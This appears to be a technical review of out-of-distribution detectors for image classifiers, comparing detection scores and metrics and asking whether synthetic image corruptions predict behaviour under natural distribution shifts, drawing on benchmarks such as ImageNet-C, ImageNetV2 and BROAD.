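# Testing out-of-distribution detectors on synthetic and natural distribution shift

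## What out-of-distribution detectors do and how they are tested

An out-of-distribution detector is a program that runs alongside a trained machine-learning model, scores each input, and flags the input when its score passes a threshold. The purpose is to identify inputs on which the model should not be trusted without a check, so that a person or a backup system can take over. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) name the European aviation safety agency among the authorities that stress the need for such monitoring. Their test case is software that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing.

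A hospital classifier reads retinal scans and recommends how urgently each patient should see a specialist. One scan comes from a make of scanner that was absent from the training data. If a detector flags that scan, should the flag mean that the image differs from the training images, or that the recommendation is probably wrong?

The two meanings came apart in a real system. De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues (2018), in *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease*, trained a referral system for Moorfields Eye Hospital in London on scans from one manufacturer's device. It recommended the wrong referral for 55 of 997 test patients, or 5.5%. On scans of 116 patients from another manufacturer's device the error rate was 46.6%, because the part of the system that maps the tissue misread the unfamiliar images and drew extra retinal layers. (The result is history,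 and the team repaired the fault: after they retrained that part with 152 labelled scans from the second device, the error rate there fell to 3.4%.)

All 116 scans from the second device were different data, but 62 of the recommendations were correct. A detector that flagged all of these scans and nothing else would have detected different data perfectly. If it had been used to detect mistakes, however, it would have rejected 62 correct referrals along with 54 wrong ones, and missed all 55 errors on the familiar device.

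Dario and colleagues sort monitors by aim. One type checks whether the system is inside the operating conditions its designers specified, another whether the input departs from the training data, and a third whether the model is likely to be wrong, which many papers treat separately, as failure detection. The first check can take very little effort. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* that medical metadata can reveal a new device or site, whereas an ink mark on a skin photograph shows up only in the image. Most of the literature on detectors concerns the second check and takes its basic terms from it.

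### In and out of distribution

In-distribution (ID) data come from the same source and process as the model's training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different source or process. The boundary between the two is hard to draw. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, illustrate this using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. They brightened the test images in steps. Their classifier labelled 93.7% of the original images correctly, then 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. Accuracy fell at every step, but nothing in the results marks the step at which the images become OOD. For their own experiments they used a factor of 3, though 2 seems equally defensible.

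Guérin and colleagues argue that only the training images are unambiguously in-distribution (ID). By convention, researchers also count held-out test images from the same dataset as ID, then choose other images to use as out-of-distribution (OOD) examples. Guérin and colleagues also offer a cleaner rule, under which a set of images is OOD if the model's accuracy on it drops below a fixed level. But that rule depends on the model and applies only to sets of images, so it cannot be used to decide whether to flag an individual scan.

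Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) propose a formal definition in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a public benchmark for detectors. A distribution is OOD if practically all of its joint probability over inputs and labels lies in a region where the training distribution has practically none. Their example is a car shown to an animal classifier, because no animal dataset pairs such a picture with the label "car". Two scanners whose images overlap a good deal would not meet this demanding standard.

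Most papers work with two looser categories. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between an input and its correct label does not, as when the weather, lighting or sensor changes. In a semantic shift, the inputs belong to classes absent from training, as when a classifier trained only on cats and dogs is shown an aeroplane. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports that OOD means semantic shift in mainstream work, but that some authors also want covariate shift detected because it often hurts accuracy.

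For the retinal scans, this choice determines whether a detector should flag images from the second device. The patients scanned with it needed the same four kinds of referral as other patients, so the shift was covariate. Zhang and colleagues treat covariate-shifted images as in-distribution, since a classifier should still recognise a blurry dog as a dog, for example. Under their convention, flagging the scans would be a false alarm. Anthony and colleagues count covariate shifts as OOD, so they would want the scans flagged. Their convention looks more useful to the hospital, because the error rate there rose from 5.5% to 46.6% even though no new classes appeared.

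Whether a change counts as covariate or semantic shift can also depend more on the task than on the image. Anthony and colleagues classify ink on a skin photograph as covariate shift, because the lesion beside it is still benign or malignant. They classify ink on a factory-made pill as semantic shift, because the ink is itself a new kind of defect.

Researchers also grade OOD data as near, meaning it closely resembles the training data, or far, meaning it hardly resembles it at all. Studies draw the line differently, sometimes within one benchmark. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues sort by content, counting other photographs of objects as near and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery as far. For ImageNet, a collection with a thousand classes, they found no clear way to judge similarity of content, so they grouped the test sets by how badly existing detectors did on them,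 calling the harder sets near. Under this second rule, near-OOD data are harder to detect by definition, so their difficulty should not be read as a finding.

### Where the test data come from

To test a detector one needs OOD inputs, and researchers get them in three ways.

Researchers can make a synthetic shift by altering data they already have, for example by adding noise, blurring, pasting in an object or rescaling a value. Guérin and colleagues note that most studies of covariate shift did this. The researchers know exactly what changed, and they can set its strength, make as many examples as they like, and compare each altered image with its original. The original label usually still applies, but a strong alteration can put it in doubt, and Guérin and colleagues question whether one heavily brightened picture still shows a dog. The deployed model may also never encounter anything like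 the alteration. Anthony and colleagues pasted squares covering 1% of the image onto chest X-rays as a diagnostic tool, and they state that such perturbations do not aim to reflect realistic deployment.

A natural shift is a difference that arose outside the experiment, such as a new scanner, hospital, year or population. Natural shifts are realistic, but experimenters have little control over them. A second hospital may differ in its equipment, patients, mix of diseases and labelling habits all at once, and a high detection rate does not show which of these differences the detector picked up. Experimenters also cannot set the strength of a natural shift, which can vary widely even between new scanners. De Fauw and colleagues found that their original system had an error rate of 46.6% on scans from a second make of scanner, but 16.4% on a small batch of 61 scans from a third make. The data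 are also scarce and slow to label. To get their reference answers, De Fauw and colleagues had to search each patient's later clinical records.

The remaining method is the constructed split, in which researchers divide real, unaltered data by some attribute, so that one part serves as ID and the other as OOD. Anthony and colleagues went through a public archive of skin photographs by hand, trained their classifiers only on pictures free of rulers, ink and colour charts, and used the pictures with ink or charts as OOD test data. Other researchers hold out whole classes. A constructed split keeps the file format, archive and labelling scheme roughly constant, but it does not control for other differences correlated with the attribute. For example, if some clinics use colour charts and others do not, the two parts also differ by clinic.

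Papers often call such data "real" or "natural" (Anthony and colleagues use the label "real covariate"). The images are real, but the researchers created the gap between training and test data. If a developer had trained on the whole archive, ink would have been in-distribution. The common practice of pairing two public datasets, such as testing a classifier of animals and vehicles on pictures of house numbers, has a similar weakness, because researchers chose the pairing even though the images are real.

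### The standard scores

Most detectors reuse quantities that the classifier already computes. For an input x, the classifier's last layer produces one number per class, the logit fᵢ(x) for class i. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The second-to-last layer produces the features h(x), a list of perhaps several hundred numbers that summarises the input.

The oldest of the standard scores is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed as a baseline:

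MSP(x) = maxᵢ pᵢ(x), where pᵢ(x) = exp fᵢ(x) / Σⱼ exp fⱼ(x)

The detector flags x when this number is low. The probability is a poor absolute measure of confidence, as Hendrycks and Gimpel stress. Their classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. The score can still work as long as OOD inputs tend to get lower values than ID inputs.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, replaced the probability with an energy score, and a high energy leads to a flag:

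E(x) = −T · log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x)/T)

T is a scaling constant called the temperature. With T = 1, the two scores are related by log MSP(x) = E(x) + maxᵢ fᵢ(x). Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the logits (5, 0, 0) and (15, 10, 10) give identical probabilities, but their energies are about −5 and −15. If a classifier tends to produce larger logits on familiar inputs, the energy retains that information, which MSP discards. Liu and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 photograph and a picture of a house number whose top probabilities are nearly equal, at 1.0 and 0.99, but whose energies are −11.19 and −7.11.

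Other scores measure distance in the space of features. The Mahalanobis distance compares h(x) with the mean feature vector μᵢ of each class in the training data and takes the nearest class:

M(x) = minᵢ (h(x) − μᵢ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h(x) − μᵢ)

S is the covariance matrix of the training features. Its inverse makes a deviation count for less along directions in which training features already vary widely, and for more along directions in which they hardly vary. The formula suits features that form a bell-shaped cloud around each class mean. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test of that assumption and rejected it for every class. Their alternative assumes no shape. It scales each feature vector to length 1, z(x) = h(x)/‖h(x)‖, and measures the distance to the k-th closest training example:

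r(x) = ‖z(x) − z₍ₖ₎‖

They used k = 50 for CIFAR-10. With either distance, a large value leads to a flag.

None of these formulas computes the probability that x came from another distribution, and Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) criticise the whole family on that basis in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A low MSP indicates that the classifier cannot decide between the classes it knows, which can happen with an ordinary but ambiguous ID input. A large feature distance indicates unusual features, but a classifier learns only the features that help it tell its own classes apart. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Because nothing in training had rewarded the network for separating dogs from cats, their features overlapped heavily, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs barely better than chance. The argument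 is most convincing for near-OOD data like this. It is less informative about how often the problem will cause errors in a given application, which has to be measured.

Two other families of detectors don't use the classifier. Reconstruction methods train a separate model to compress and rebuild ID inputs, and flag inputs that it rebuilds badly. Density methods estimate how probable an input is under the training distribution and flag improbable ones, but Li and colleagues note that density models have sometimes assigned higher probability to OOD inputs than to ID inputs.

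### Measuring a detector

The usual summary metric is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher OOD score than a random ID input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Computing it doesn't require choosing a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that swapping the positive and negative classes also leaves it unchanged, provided the sign of the score is reversed.

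Their paper contains early examples of artificial, natural and split data, all scored with MSP. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, noise gave an AUROC of 0.97 and real scenery gave 0.95. The order reversed for a classifier of CIFAR-100, a related set with a hundred classes, where noise gave 0.88 and scenery 0.91. For a program that labels parts of speech, trained on *Wall Street Journal* articles, the natural shift to tweets gave 0.80 and the shift to weblogs only 0.61. Splitting a dataset by holding out five of twenty newsgroup topics gave 0.75. The tasks and models differ too much to rank the three sources, but these 2016 results already showed that doing well on noise did not guarantee doing well on a different kind of real text or image.

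A deployed detector needs a threshold, and several metrics measure its performance at a given threshold. The most common is the false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate (FPR95), but papers differ on which class is positive. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs the detector wrongly flags when it correctly flags 95% of OOD inputs. Liu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues treat ID as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs the detector wrongly accepts when it correctly accepts 95% of ID inputs.

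The two versions of FPR95 can differ widely. Suppose ID scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and OOD scores follow one with a mean 3 higher and standard deviation 2. FPR95 is then 25% with ID as the positive class and 61% with OOD as the positive class. The ID-positive version has a practical advantage because one can set its threshold before deployment from ID data alone, whereas finding the threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs requires OOD data.

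Studies of monitoring often report the true-positive rate (TPR) at 5% FPR, which is the share of shifted inputs that the detector flags when its threshold is set so that it falsely flags 5% of ID inputs. For single inputs, this equals 100% minus the ID-positive FPR95. A batch test judges a group of inputs at once, so its TPR is the share of shifted batches that it flags.

Different metrics can also rank the same detectors differently. Liu and colleagues tested MSP and the energy score on a CIFAR-10 classifier with six OOD datasets. On average, the energy score cut FPR95 from 51% to 33% but raised AUROC only from 0.909 to 0.919. On a dataset of textures, the energy score had a better FPR95 than MSP but a worse AUROC (0.852 against 0.885). A reader who sees only one of the two metrics can therefore rank the detectors wrongly for the intended use.

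### Separation and base rates

A simplified case shows how AUROC relates to the TPR at a fixed false positive rate. Suppose ID and OOD scores are normally distributed with the same variance, and the OOD mean is d standard deviations above the ID mean. In units of that standard deviation, the difference between a random OOD score and a random ID score has mean d and variance 2, so AUROC = Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A threshold that flags 5% of ID inputs is 1.645 standard deviations above the ID mean, so the TPR there is Φ(d − 1.645).

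Now let 10,000 scans pass through the detector, of which 1%, or 100, are OOD.

| | d = 3 | d = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| TPR at 5% FPR | 91% | 26% |
| True alarms (of 100 OOD scans) | 91 | 26 |
| False alarms (of 9,900 ID scans) | 495 | 495 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 16% | 5% |

About five in six of the detector's alarms are false, despite its excellent AUROC of 0.98, because the base rate of OOD scans is low. On a test set with as many OOD scans as ID scans, 95% of its alarms at the same threshold would be correct, as would 84% of even the weak detector's. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that AUROC is not ideal when one class is much more common than the other, so they also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which changes with the base rate.

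A hospital could respond by raising the threshold. If it tolerates false alarms on only 0.1% of ID scans, the detector with d = 3 raises about 10 false alarms and 46 true ones. Most alarms are then correct, but the detector misses more than half of the OOD scans. At the same false alarm rate, the detector with d = 1 catches about 2 of the 100 OOD scans. Whether a detector is usable at a low base rate therefore depends heavily on d.

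A detector's d depends on the OOD dataset. Sun and colleagues tested the Mahalanobis distance on one CIFAR-10 classifier against five OOD datasets. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, the detector also accepted 6% of OOD images from the easiest dataset and 84% from Places365, a collection of scenery. Under the normal model, these rates imply d of about 3.2 and 0.7. The formula then predicts AUROCs of 0.99 and 0.68, close to the measured 0.99 and 0.70. With the detector and model unchanged, switching the OOD dataset was enough to cover slightly more than the full range of the table.

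## Do corrupted photographs predict behaviour on naturally different ones?

Synthetic tests take less work than natural ones and could replace them if their results carried over. Researchers have examined this most thoroughly for ordinary image classifiers trained on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. These studies measured the classifier's accuracy and confidence, and most did not run a detector on the shifted images. Their results are relevant to detection because MSP and similar scores use the same classifier output.

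### How the two kinds of test set are made

In 2019, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, which they made by applying a fixed list of corruptions to the ordinary test images. The corruptions come from four families: noise, blur, weather (such as simulated fog and snow) and digital damage (such as JPEG compression). Each corruption has five severities, and each corrupted copy keeps the label of its original. Studies use 15 or 16 corruption types. With 16, every image has 80 corrupted copies, so the 50,000 ImageNet test images become four million and the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images become 800,000. Several corruptions imitate conditions a camera might encounter. In *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (2021), Salvador, Voleti and colleagues relate brightness changes to daylight, Gaussian noise to poor light and defocus blur to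 poor focus.

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) call a shift natural if the test images are unmodified. Their main example is ImageNetV2, which Benjamin Recht and colleagues made about a decade after the original ImageNet test set. They tried to repeat the original collection procedure as closely as possible. Classifiers still do worse on the new images, although people classify both sets about equally well.

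ObjectNet contains photographs of objects at random rotations, against varied backgrounds and from varied viewpoints. Researchers score ImageNet models on the 113 classes it shares with ImageNet. ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches of them. ImageNet-A contains labelled images from Flickr and other sites, selected because one network, a ResNet-50, misclassified them.

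These sets are natural to different degrees. ImageNetV2 comes closest to a naturally occurring shift, because its makers were trying to avoid one. The ObjectNet photographers staged their shift. ImageNet-A depends on the mistakes of a single network, a ResNet-50, and Taori and colleagues found that this distorts the results. Models less accurate than the ResNet-50 score close to chance on ImageNet-A, while above that level each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A.

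### Accuracy and confidence as severity rises

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts N predictions into bins B₁, B₂, … by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size:

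ECE = Σₛ (|Bₛ|/N) · |acc(Bₛ) − conf(Bₛ)|

If a classifier makes half its predictions with 90% confidence and gets 70% of them right, and makes the other half with 60% confidence and gets 60% right, its ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) measured accuracy and ECE on all 80 combinations of corruption and severity, for a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer network on ImageNet. They compared the plain softmax probability with several methods meant to improve it. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant fitted on held-out ID images. Dropout runs the network many times with random units switched off and averages the outputs. An ensemble averages ten networks trained from different random starting points. They also tried variational inference, which learns a distribution over each weight, and versions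 of variational inference and dropout that need less computation because they alter only the last layer.

Accuracy and calibration worsened for every method as corruption severity rose. The table gives the median and upper quartile of expected calibration error (ECE) over the corrupted test sets.

| | CIFAR-10-C, median | CIFAR-10-C, upper quartile | ImageNet-C, median | ImageNet-C, upper quartile |
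|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

On CIFAR-10-C, temperature scaling looks nearly as good as an ensemble at the median but much worse at the upper quartile. A developer who tested only mild corruptions might reasonably choose temperature scaling because it takes less compute, then find out later that it fails under stronger corruptions. Its fitted constant corrects the network's overconfidence on ID images, but the same correction may not suit blurred ones.

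Ensembles were the best method overall, and five networks gave most of the benefit of ten. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not help, so the advantage doesn't seem to come from size alone. But the ranking depended on the dataset. On rotated and translated handwritten digits, variational inference performed best under strong shifts, but Ovadia and colleagues could not get it to work well on larger problems.

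Their covariate shifts in images were all synthetic. They also ran one test on real DNA sequences, with ten classes of bacteria as ID and sixty others as OOD. Ensembles again did best, but on the mixture of known and unknown bacteria, fewer than 65% of the predictions made with at least 90% confidence were correct.

### Effective robustness

A training method that raises a model's accuracy on ImageNet-C may have made the model more robust, or it may simply have made it a better classifier on every test set. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions to distinguish between these two explanations.

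Their calculation starts from 78 standard models, trained on ImageNet without any special attempt at robustness. Each model f has an accuracy acc₁(f) on the ordinary test set and acc₂(f) on the shifted one. Taori and colleagues rescale both accuracies with the logit function, log(a/(1 − a)), and fit a straight line through the 78 points. The line gives a function β, which predicts the shifted accuracy of a standard model from its ordinary accuracy. The effective robustness of any model is the amount by which it beats this prediction:

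ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

As an invented example, suppose the fitted line predicts that the odds of a correct answer halve on the shifted test set. A standard model with 80% ordinary accuracy has odds of 4 to 1, so β predicts odds of 2 to 1, or 66.7% accuracy. If the model scores exactly that, its ρ is zero. A larger standard model with 90% ordinary accuracy has odds of 9 to 1, which halve to 4.5 to 1, or 81.8%. If it scores 81.8%, its ρ is also zero, even though it beats the first model by 15 points on the shifted images.

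Suppose someone retrains the first model to resist noise, and its ordinary accuracy falls to 75% and its shifted accuracy to 64%. The prediction for a 75% model is 60%, so ρ is +4 points. But the retrained model does 2.7 points worse on the shifted images than the original model. Taori and colleagues call this difference relative robustness, τ, and argue that a useful method should make both ρ and τ positive.

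The pattern in the example occurred in practice. Adversarial training trains a model on images with small perturbations chosen to fool it. On a test set of video frames, where a model's score is its worst result among neighbouring frames, adversarially trained models had an average ρ of 6.7 points, so on average they did better than their standard accuracy predicted. But the average τ for the ResNet-50 models was −8.5 points, which means they were on average less accurate than they would have been without adversarial training.

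For ImageNetV2, the line fits the standard models almost perfectly (r² = 1.00 after rounding), and for ObjectNet r² is 0.95. Few other models are above the line. Among accurate models, the main exceptions were trained on far more data, and their gains on ImageNetV2 were small: 2.1 points for a network trained on 11,000 classes and 1.5 for several trained on a billion Instagram images. Extra data did not always help, since another network, trained on 300 million images, had a ρ of −0.23 points.

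Taori and colleagues then correlated the non-standard models' effective robustness on synthetic shifts with their effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24 for the average over image corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial perturbations. Several models resisted corruptions well but gained little or nothing on ImageNetV2.

I think the exact correlation of 0.24 on ImageNetV2 is open to some doubt. If ordinary accuracy already accounts for almost everything there and the best gains are about two points, noise in the measurements could weaken any correlation. But Taori and colleagues report similar conclusions for their other natural test sets.

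The results also vary more than one average suggests. Some single corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, tracked the natural sets better than others, although training on them produced little effective robustness. Training with heavily altered images did help on ImageNet-R, where one combination of such methods reached a ρ of 11.2 points.

### Choosing corruptions that predict better

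If some corruptions are more informative than others, choosing them carefully might improve the test. In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) looked for rules for choosing them.

They started with 40 candidate corruptions and measured how much each pair overlaps, meaning how far training on one protects against the other. Suppose an ordinary network keeps 40% of its accuracy on blurred images, one trained on blur keeps 80%, and one trained on noise keeps 60%. Noise training then gives (60 − 40)/(80 − 40), or half, of the protection against blur that blur training gives. They computed the same fraction in the other direction and averaged the two, setting negative results to zero. If blur training gives 30% of the protection against noise that noise training gives, the overlap is 0.4.

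Each corruption has 40 overlap scores, and a clustering algorithm grouped corruptions with similar scores into six categories. Five have an obvious visual meaning (spatial transformations, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour distortions) and the sixth is a mixture. To check these categories, Laugros and colleagues measured how much accuracy 21 models lost under each corruption. The mean correlation between losses was 0.67 for pairs of corruptions in the same category and 0.10 for pairs in different categories.

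They then drew a thousand random selections for each of several designs, and correlated the models' average loss on each selection with their loss on five natural test sets. Three properties helped:

- **Coverage.** With six corruptions in total, the mean correlation was 0.668 when they came from two categories and 0.716 when they came from all six.
- **Balance.** With twelve corruptions from six categories, it was 0.740 when every category had two, and 0.680 in the most lopsided selections.
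- **Size.** With all six categories equally represented, it rose from 0.716 for six corruptions to 0.748 for eighteen.

ImageNet-C had a mean correlation of 0.702, so the improvement from better selection is modest on average. It is larger for some test sets, such as ImageNet-R, where the correlation rose from 0.565 with ImageNet-C to 0.707 with the balanced selections of eighteen. On ImageNetV2, however, the correlation fell from 0.857 to 0.785, and Laugros and colleagues do not know why.

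### Why the correlations differ

Two teams report correlations of 0.24 and 0.857 between ImageNetV2 and image corruptions. Most of the difference is probably because they correlate different quantities. Laugros and colleagues use the raw loss of accuracy, acc₁ − acc₂, while Taori and colleagues first remove whatever ordinary accuracy predicts.

In the invented example, the standard model with 80% accuracy loses 13.3 points on the shifted images and the one with 90% loses 8.2, though both have a ρ of zero. If the 90% model also loses less on corrupted images, the raw losses will correlate across the two tests even though neither model has any special robustness.

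Laugros and colleagues write that raw losses can be compared only between models with similar ordinary accuracy, and that their models meet this condition. However, their models range from a small ResNet-18 to a large ResNeXt-101 trained with extra data, so ordinary accuracy probably still explains part of the correlation. The teams also used different models and somewhat different corruptions.

The results are therefore compatible. Losses on corrupted images help predict losses on naturally different ones, and a varied, balanced set of corruptions improves the prediction. But these losses add much less information once a developer knows the model's ordinary accuracy, which is usually measured first. Laugros and colleagues do not report effective robustness for their selections, so it is unknown whether better selection would raise the figure of 0.24.

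### Calibration on both kinds of shift

Salvador and colleagues tested methods for correcting confidence on corrupted images and on natural sets. Two existing methods, CPCS and TransCal, use unlabelled images from the new distribution to give more weight to the ID images that resemble them, then fit a temperature. Salvador and colleagues proposed a simpler alternative, surrogate adaptive calibration (SAC), which has four steps:

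1. Pixelate a set of labelled ID images at five strengths, and keep the clean set as a sixth.
2. Fit a separate temperature to each of the six sets.
3. Compute the classifier's mean confidence on the new, unlabelled images.
4. Apply the temperature from whichever of the six sets has the closest mean confidence.

The assumption is that two shifts that lower mean confidence equally will need about the same correction. A variant called STS skips the matching and fits one temperature to all six sets together. The table gives ECE in percent on natural shifts. The ImageNetV2 column is for the matched-frequency version. Office-Home contains pictures of 65 kinds of object in four styles (art, clip art, product pictures and real-world pictures). Its column gives the average ECE over all twelve ways of training on one style and testing on another.

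| | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-Sketch | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 8.77 | 22.29 | 13.95 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.81 | 16.09 | 13.89 |
| CPCS | 5.29 | 38.79 | 13.89 |
| TransCal | 12.26 | 52.24 | 11.25 |
| SAC | 4.44 | 10.71 | 14.32 |
| STS | 4.71 | 15.86 | 12.47 |

CPCS and TransCal improved calibration on strongly corrupted ImageNet images, but on sketches they made it far worse than no correction. SAC did well on both, which is evidence that pixelated images can sometimes stand in for a natural shift. On Office-Home, however, SAC did slightly worse than the plain softmax, and TransCal had the best average. The Office-Home models had already trained on unlabelled pictures in the target style, so differences from the ImageNet results may not come from the images alone. Even so, a developer who picked a method by its results on corruptions, or on one natural set, could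 easily have picked badly for another natural set.

Salvador and colleagues also mention a 2020 study by Zachary Nado and colleagues, who recomputed a network's internal normalisation statistics from the new images at prediction time. This improved accuracy on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C but reduced it on the naturally different images of ImageNetV2.

### Six newer models

Most of these models are old. In a recent paper, *Representation Trajectories Matters*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) compared six pretrained networks, including CLIP, which learned from pairs of images and captions. They left each network unchanged, trained small classifiers on its intermediate and final layers, and combined the predictions. To isolate the contribution of the intermediate layers, they subtracted the gain from combining two final-layer classifiers.

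On CIFAR-100-C, the corrupted version of CIFAR-100, the method improved accuracy in 169 of 180 combinations of model, corruption and severity, and average accuracy rose for all six models. The tests of natural shift used Office-Home and PACS, a similar collection of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, and each test was on a style absent from training. Accuracy improved in 39 of 48 cases, with average gains after the subtraction of 3.01 points on PACS and 0.65 on Office-Home.

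The synthetic result correctly indicated that the method would usually help, but it was a poor guide to which model would benefit most. ResNet-50 had the largest gain on CIFAR-100-C, at 3.11 points, but came fifth of six on both PACS (2.44) and Office-Home (0.56). CLIP gained on the corruptions and lost slightly on both natural sets. Six models are too few for a firm conclusion about rankings, and the datasets differ in task as well as in type of shift.

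### Consequences for detectors

AUROC measures how well a score ranks shifted inputs above ID ones, and neither accuracy nor calibration measures that. If a classifier gives every clean image a confidence of 0.99 and every blurred image 0.90, but gets only half of the blurred images right, it is poorly calibrated on them, with an ECE of 0.40, yet MSP separates the two groups perfectly. Making a model more robust to a corruption can also make the corruption harder to detect. If robust training makes a classifier equally accurate on clean and blurred images, with the same distribution of confidence on both, MSP has an AUROC of 0.5, though there is also little reason to flag the blur.

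For this reason, neither the weak correlation that Taori and colleagues found nor the stronger ones that Laugros and colleagues found show whether a detector chosen on ImageNet-C will work on ImageNetV2. De la Jara and colleagues did score detectors, but their benchmark did not include CIFAR-100-C, PACS or Office-Home.

The calibration results apply more directly when the aim is to catch wrong predictions. An operator might send every prediction with less than 80% confidence to a person, expecting at least 80% of the remainder to be correct. On ImageNet-Sketch, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was still 16 points after temperature scaling on ID images. Since networks tend to become more overconfident under shift, a threshold chosen on ID data would probably let through more errors than the operator planned for.

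## Detector benchmarks that mix corruptions, new classes and natural changes

To learn whether a detector that flags corrupted photographs also flags naturally different ones, researchers have to run the same detector on both. Several ImageNet-based benchmarks come close to doing this. Researchers designed them mostly to compare detectors, so the natural test data are often sparse or mixed with other data, but the results still help answer the question.

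### Five kinds of shift in BROAD

Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023), in *Expecting The Unexpected*, argue that existing detectors reliably catch only the kinds of unexpected input that their designers had in mind. To test this they assembled BROAD, a benchmark with ImageNet as the ID data and twelve OOD test sets in five groups:

- three sets of photographs of new classes (iNaturalist, OpenImage-O and ImageNet-O)
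- two sets of adversarial images, which are ImageNet images with small changes computed to fool a classifier
- two sets of generated images, one from BigGAN (an older image generator) and one from a diffusion model, each with 25 pictures per ImageNet class
- four corruptions from ImageNet-C (blur, noise, snow and brightness), all at the highest severity
- one set of 2,000 photographs that each show at least two ImageNet classes prominently, such as a banana and a laptop, so that no single label is correct

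They computed 17 existing scores on a ResNet-50 and on a vision transformer (ViT), a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The table gives the AUROC of five scores on the ResNet-50. GradNorm uses the size of the gradients with respect to the classifier's weights. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how far the features depart from their usual range. The Mahalanobis row uses distances averaged over all layers of the network.

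| | New classes | Adversarial | Generated | Corruptions | Multiple labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Energy | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| GradNorm | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| ViM | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.30 |

ViM had the best AUROC of the 17 scores on new classes but did no better than chance on photographs with several labels, where plain MSP was best. The Mahalanobis score did worse than chance on those photographs. In 70% of pairs, it ranked the photograph with two classes as more typical than the ordinary one.

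Much of the strong performance in the corruption column comes from the choice of severity. Noise at full strength cut the classifier's accuracy from 74% to 6%, and all 17 scores had an AUROC of at least 0.90 on the noisy images. The brightness change left accuracy at 56%, and AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.76. The average over the four corruptions therefore mostly reflects performance on severely degraded images.

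Group averages also hide reversals between test sets of the same kind. On the BigGAN images, GradNorm had an AUROC of 0.76 and the energy score had 0.42, but on the diffusion images they had 0.55 and 0.73. Among the new classes, MSP scored 0.88 on iNaturalist and a Mahalanobis distance on the last layer scored 0.63, but on ImageNet-O they scored 0.29 and 0.84. ImageNet-O consists of images to which a ResNet-50 gave high confidence, so a confidence score on a ResNet-50 was bound to do poorly on them. On the ViT, MSP scored 0.82 on the same images.

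A developer who tested a detector on only one corruption could badly misjudge it. A Mahalanobis distance computed on the ResNet-50's first block of layers had an AUROC of 0.98 on noise but 0.46 on blur. On the ViT, the corresponding score had an AUROC of 0.07 on snow, so it nearly always ranked snowy pictures as more typical than clean ones.

The choice of network matters about as much as the choice of test set. Of the 17 scores, the last-layer Mahalanobis distance had the best average on the ViT (0.78) and the third-worst on the ResNet-50 (0.62).

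To address this problem, Guille-Escuret and colleagues combined up to eight scores. They fitted a mixture of ten Gaussian distributions to the combinations of scores that correctly classified ID images produce, then flagged images whose combination was improbable under that mixture. This can catch an image whose scores are each unremarkable but rarely occur together. On the ViT, the combination averaged 0.84 over the five groups, compared with 0.78 for the best single score. On the ResNet-50, it averaged 0.74, compared with 0.72. The combination rarely beat the best single score within a group, but a developer does not know in advance which score that will be.

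### Shifted images as in-distribution data

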